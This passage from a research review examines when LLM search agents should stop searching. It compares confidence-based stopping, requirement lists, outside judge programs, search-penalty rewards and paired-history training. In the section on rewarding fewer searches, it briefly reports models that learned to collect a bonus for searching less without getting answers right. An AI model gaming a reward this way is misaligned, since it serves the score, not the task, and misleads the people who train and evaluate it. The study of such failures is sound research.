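The simplest rule is to stop when the model is confident. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for fact-checking. At each step, the model judges the claim true or false if it is confident, and otherwise writes another search query. Once it reaches a fixed limit on searches, it has to give a verdict.

On 559 claims, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as two earlier systems, and its searches cost $0.20, compared with $2.93 and $3.67 for theirs. But many of these claims hardly needed a search. GPT-4o did as well or slightly better without the search tool on two of the three sets of claims. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether confidence is a good guide to when to stop searching if the answer depends on what the agent finds.

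The model's confidence also depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning. On one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its verdicts without searching when it wrote out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most claims when it had to skip that step.

Xie, Xing and colleagues also tried forcing the model to search. On another 631 claims, requiring at least one search raised the search cost from $0.44 to $0.83 without improving accuracy. Requiring two made accuracy slightly worse, but the system may not have fully enforced that rule. Two searches per claim would have cost $1.33 at the stated price of about $0.00105 per search, and the reported cost was only $0.87.

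Later work found that models often misjudge when they need to search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models describe 500 people, products and other things mentioned in real chats. Each model answered without searching, with a required search, and when free to choose whether to search. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for four of the models.

| Model | No search | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Share of questions it chose to search | Best choice in hindsight |
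|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot, while Llama always searched. The last column overstates what a better rule could achieve, because it uses the better of two answers, chosen after both were scored, and some of the differences in score are due to chance.

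### Predicting the value of another search

Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it needs help, instead of asking the model. When the classifier decided whether to search, Mistral searched on 73% of questions and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. One version of Qwen3-30B searched on 68% of questions instead of 95%, and its score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81.

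With searches limited to 40% of questions, the classifier beat the model's own choices for five of six open models and tied for the other. This comparison favours the classifier because it could reserve searches for the questions that seemed to need them most, while the models' search requests were granted in the order the questions came until the budget ran out.

These tests allowed one search per question, so they concern whether to start searching, not when to stop. Predicting whether a sixth search would help an agent that has already done five is harder, because it depends on what the search engine will return as well as on the model's knowledge. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether a search would help, but these were unreliable.

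*SearchHorizonBench* (2026) estimates how much a good prediction would be worth. Let $g$ be the expected gain in accuracy from another search, $k$ the number of tokens it is expected to use, and $\lambda$ the price of a token. In essence, the agent should search again if

$$g > \lambda k$$

Fletcher and Stevenson make the same kind of comparison, between the value of the next document and the cost of reading it. At one token price, knowing $g$ for each question improved the combined score for accuracy and cost by 2.48 points over the best fixed rule. Knowing $k$ alone gave no detectable improvement. When tokens were free, the predictions did no better than always searching, so they helped by avoiding searches that weren't worth the price.

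No real controller achieved the 2.48 points. The estimates of $g$ came from trying both options in advance, and the score didn't account for the resources those trials used.

### Writing the requirements before the search

A list of requirements gives an agent a basis for stopping other than its own confidence. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that prepares sales staff for customer meetings. A model first expands the request into an outline of questions. It has no search tool at this stage, so the outline can't drift toward whatever is easiest to find. A planner then groups the questions into steps. The agent assigned to each step lists what it must collect and searches until it judges that it has everything on the list.

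In one example, about Japan's elderly population, the list includes the number of people aged 65 and over in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, their share of the population, and the growth rate for each decade. The agent must take the figures from three named organisations and note any disagreement between them. The list is a written version of the mental list people use when they search, and a single article is unlikely to cover everything on it.

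The researchers tested the system on ten customers and scored each report from 1 to 5 on 124 questions. The table shows the version that uses GPT-4.1.

| Version | Average score | Questions scored 4 or 5 | Tool calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 82.1% | 417 | 47 |
| Without the agents' lists | 4.02 | 73.7% | 288 | 43 |
| One step at a time, with all earlier results in context | 4.10 | 76.4% | 480 | 222 |

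The lists increased tool calls by 45% but added only four minutes, because many steps run at the same time. More searching alone does not seem to be enough, since the one-step-at-a-time version made the most calls and still scored lower than the full system. But its longer context may have lowered its score, and Choubey and colleagues did not test agents that searched just as much without lists. The scores also measure how detailed and useful the answers are and don't directly measure whether the claims are true.

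A list helps only if it specifies the right evidence. An agent that needs "three sources on magnesium and sleep" could stop after two articles and the small trial, while one that needs "the largest trial that compared magnesium with a placebo" would have to look for the decisive evidence. Agents don't reliably make such lists unprompted. Liu and colleagues found that in 27.5% of attempts to update software documentation, the agent had seen relevant evidence but began writing without turning it into a complete checklist.

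### Reopening a search from outside

An agent can decide too soon that it has met its requirements, and a prompt can't restart it once it has stopped. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) therefore run the agent inside a separate program. When the agent completes an evaluation or stops, the program sends a summary of the evidence to a judge model. Based on the judge's advice, the program does nothing, sends a correction, or tells the agent to continue.

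The agent, which uses GPT-5.5, searches among experiments instead of web pages. Its task is to improve the formula that a global vegetation model uses to predict fires. In the clearest run, it found two formulas with almost the same overall score.

| Formula | Overall score | Change in score for boreal forests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

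The formula with the best overall score did badly in boreal forests. The judge looked at each region separately and advised against accepting that formula. A research agent faces a similar choice when a candidate fits most of the clues but fails an important one.

The program also prevented two early stops. In one run it made the agent try further combinations of ideas, none of which justified replacing the original formula. In another it blocked the agent from finishing with a formula whose score was within the range of chance variation. Without the program, agents tended to write their report after one shallow pass, even when the prompt included a paragraph encouraging them to borrow ideas from other fields.

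These few runs show that an outside program can keep an agent working, but not how often the extra work improves the result or what it costs. Roh and Han's *HALT* experiment, which forced a small agent to keep searching, is closer to web research and gives better evidence that extra searches can find missing facts.

### Rewarding fewer searches

Reinforcement learning can also change when an agent stops. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, reward a model for reaching the right answer with few searches. In one version of their method, the reward for a right answer after $m$ searches is

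$$r = \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of searches, here 4. A right answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer always earns zero. When the researchers instead added a separate bonus for searching less, models learned to collect the bonus without getting the answer right.

This version uses PPO, a standard training algorithm. Another version uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. That version gives the full reward to right answers that needed the fewest searches. The table compares both versions on a set of general-knowledge questions with Search-R1, whose reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

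| Algorithm and model size | Searches per question, Search-R1 → with penalty | Accuracy, Search-R1 → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7 billion parameters | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% |
| PPO, 3 billion | 1.74 → 1.01 | 40.3% → 35.5% |
| GRPO, 7 billion | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 1.43 → 1.01 | 40.4% → 44.4% |

The larger PPO model made 68% fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy, but the smaller one's accuracy fell by nearly five points. The reward may not account for all of the reduction in searches, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the models to search only when necessary.

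All four models ended up searching about once per question. That suits questions that a single passage can answer, but it could teach an agent to trust the first answer it sees. The reward depends only on the answer and the number of searches, so a lucky guess earns at least as much as a well-supported answer. In a clean collection, the first stated answer is usually right, so training would rarely penalize an agent for accepting it. Search-R1 already showed this habit in the *EchoSpec* experiment. The search penalty was tested only on ordinary question sets, so the results can't show whether the penalty makes the habit worse.

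*AdaTIR* (2026) criticises the method for a 14.2% relative drop in accuracy on a mathematics competition, where the tool was a code interpreter. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop from 23.3% to 20.0% is a difference of one problem.

A better-supported concern is that the penalty may stop a model from learning to use its tools at all. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can have this effect. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a milder penalty, which applies only to calls above a budget $B$:

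$$R = -\alpha \, \frac{\max(0,\ n - B)}{B}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With a budget of six, an agent that makes nine calls loses $0.5\alpha$, and one that makes six or fewer calls loses nothing. The penalty therefore gives an agent no reason to stop before it reaches the budget. The budget is based on a known solution to each training task, and developers rarely have such solutions for open-ended research.

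*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) corrects both late and early stopping during training. After several results in a row with little useful information, the model gets a message to stop searching, much like the harness rule that ends a search after five useless results. If the model tries to stop while its recent results are still useful but it isn't yet confident in the right answer, it gets a message to search once more. Because the training program has the right answer, a model that is confident in a wrong one can still get the message to continue. After training, the model has to decide when to stop without these messages.

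### Teaching the difference one fact makes

*CaRT* trains a model on pairs of histories that differ in a single piece of evidence. In the medical version, one model plays a doctor and another plays a patient with a known illness. After each answer, a third model tries 50 times to diagnose the patient, and its success rate shows whether the conversation contains enough information.

1. The researchers find a question whose answer raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They label the conversation up to that answer "stop".
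2. They replace that last question with another one that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label the new version "continue".
3. GPT-4o writes a reason for each label, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns from the labels and reasons.

The two conversations in each pair are equally long and almost identical, so the model can't tell them apart by counting turns. In three example conversations, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did rely on that shortcut, becoming more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. A model trained on pairs became much more likely to stop when the decisive answer arrived.

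The full method led to better diagnoses than always asking a fixed number of questions equal to the method's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training data. Also training the model to state its confidence made no significant difference. A further round of reinforcement learning tended to make the conversations longer.

The case for the written reasons is weaker. On 102 conversations, half of which contained the decisive fact, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 84.9%, but adding the reasons lowered it to 66.3%. The researchers argue that reasons help the model generalise, because a classifier applied to the model's internal state did better with the reasons (77%) than without them (65%). That test used only about 31 conversations, too few to establish a difference.

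Web research is harder because web pages can be wrong, whereas the simulated patients were instructed to stick to the facts of their case. But developers could use the same method by pairing a history in which the agent reads the large magnesium trial with one in which it reads another magazine article instead. They could also label histories "continue" when the last page states an answer without supporting it. That would target the fault seen in *DRNoise*, but *CaRT* did not test this labeling.

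### Who decides that the evidence is enough?

In both FIRE and the sales system, the model that gathers the evidence also decides whether there is enough. If an agent leans toward "yes" on magnesium, it may accept the small trial as meeting a requirement for "good trial evidence". Models can sometimes judge their own results well. They recognised nearly all the useless results from a broken search tool, although they had no answer to favour in that experiment.

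Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that an agent's assessment of its own work shares the bias that caused the problem, and that an outside judge avoids this. However, their judge is also GPT-5.5. A separate copy of the model did not produce the agent's reasoning, but it may have the same biases from training.

Even a judge that uses a different model from the agent can let it stop too early if the judge sees only the pages that the agent found. With the numbers from the earlier magnesium example, a judge that sees two independent supporting pages and assumes neutral queries found them would put the probability that magnesium works at 95% and let the agent stop. If the queries were "magnesium sleep benefits" and another like it, the correct probability would be 59%. The judge therefore needs to see the queries as well as the pages.

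Fixed criteria can work without a judge's general impression if they are specific. On *DRNoise*, requiring two independent records helped GPT-5.4 far more than a general instruction to verify, but the requirement's writer knew which kind of document to distrust. If an agent writes its own criteria after reading the user's guess, it may require only evidence for that guess. Having another model write the criteria from the question, without the guess, would avoid this.

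A judge or a checklist can show that evidence is missing, but finding it takes another search. FIRE's results suggest that requiring just any search isn't enough. Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for opposing evidence had much larger effects, although it made MiniMax less accurate.

| Check before the agent may stop | If it never found the large trial | If it found the trial but dismissed it |
|---|---|---|
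| Judgement by another model | Helps if the judge sees the queries or notices what is missing | Helps if the judge reads the trial fairly |
| Fixed criteria | Help if they ask for a large trial with a placebo | Help if something other than the agent checks them |
| Required search for counter-evidence | Likely to find the trial | Little help |

The required search is the easiest of the three checks to add, since it takes one sentence in the prompt and often only one or two more searches. An outside judge seems better suited to an agent such as GLM-5, which usually opened the counter-evidence but often still accepted the wrong guess. These are inferences from separate experiments, because nobody has yet compared the three checks on the same agent and questions.

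Strict checks can also make an agent search for too long. If the large magnesium trial did not exist, an agent that had to find such a trial before stopping would search until its budget ran out. Any such check needs a limit on how often it can send the agent back, and it must let the agent answer that the evidence is inconclusive.
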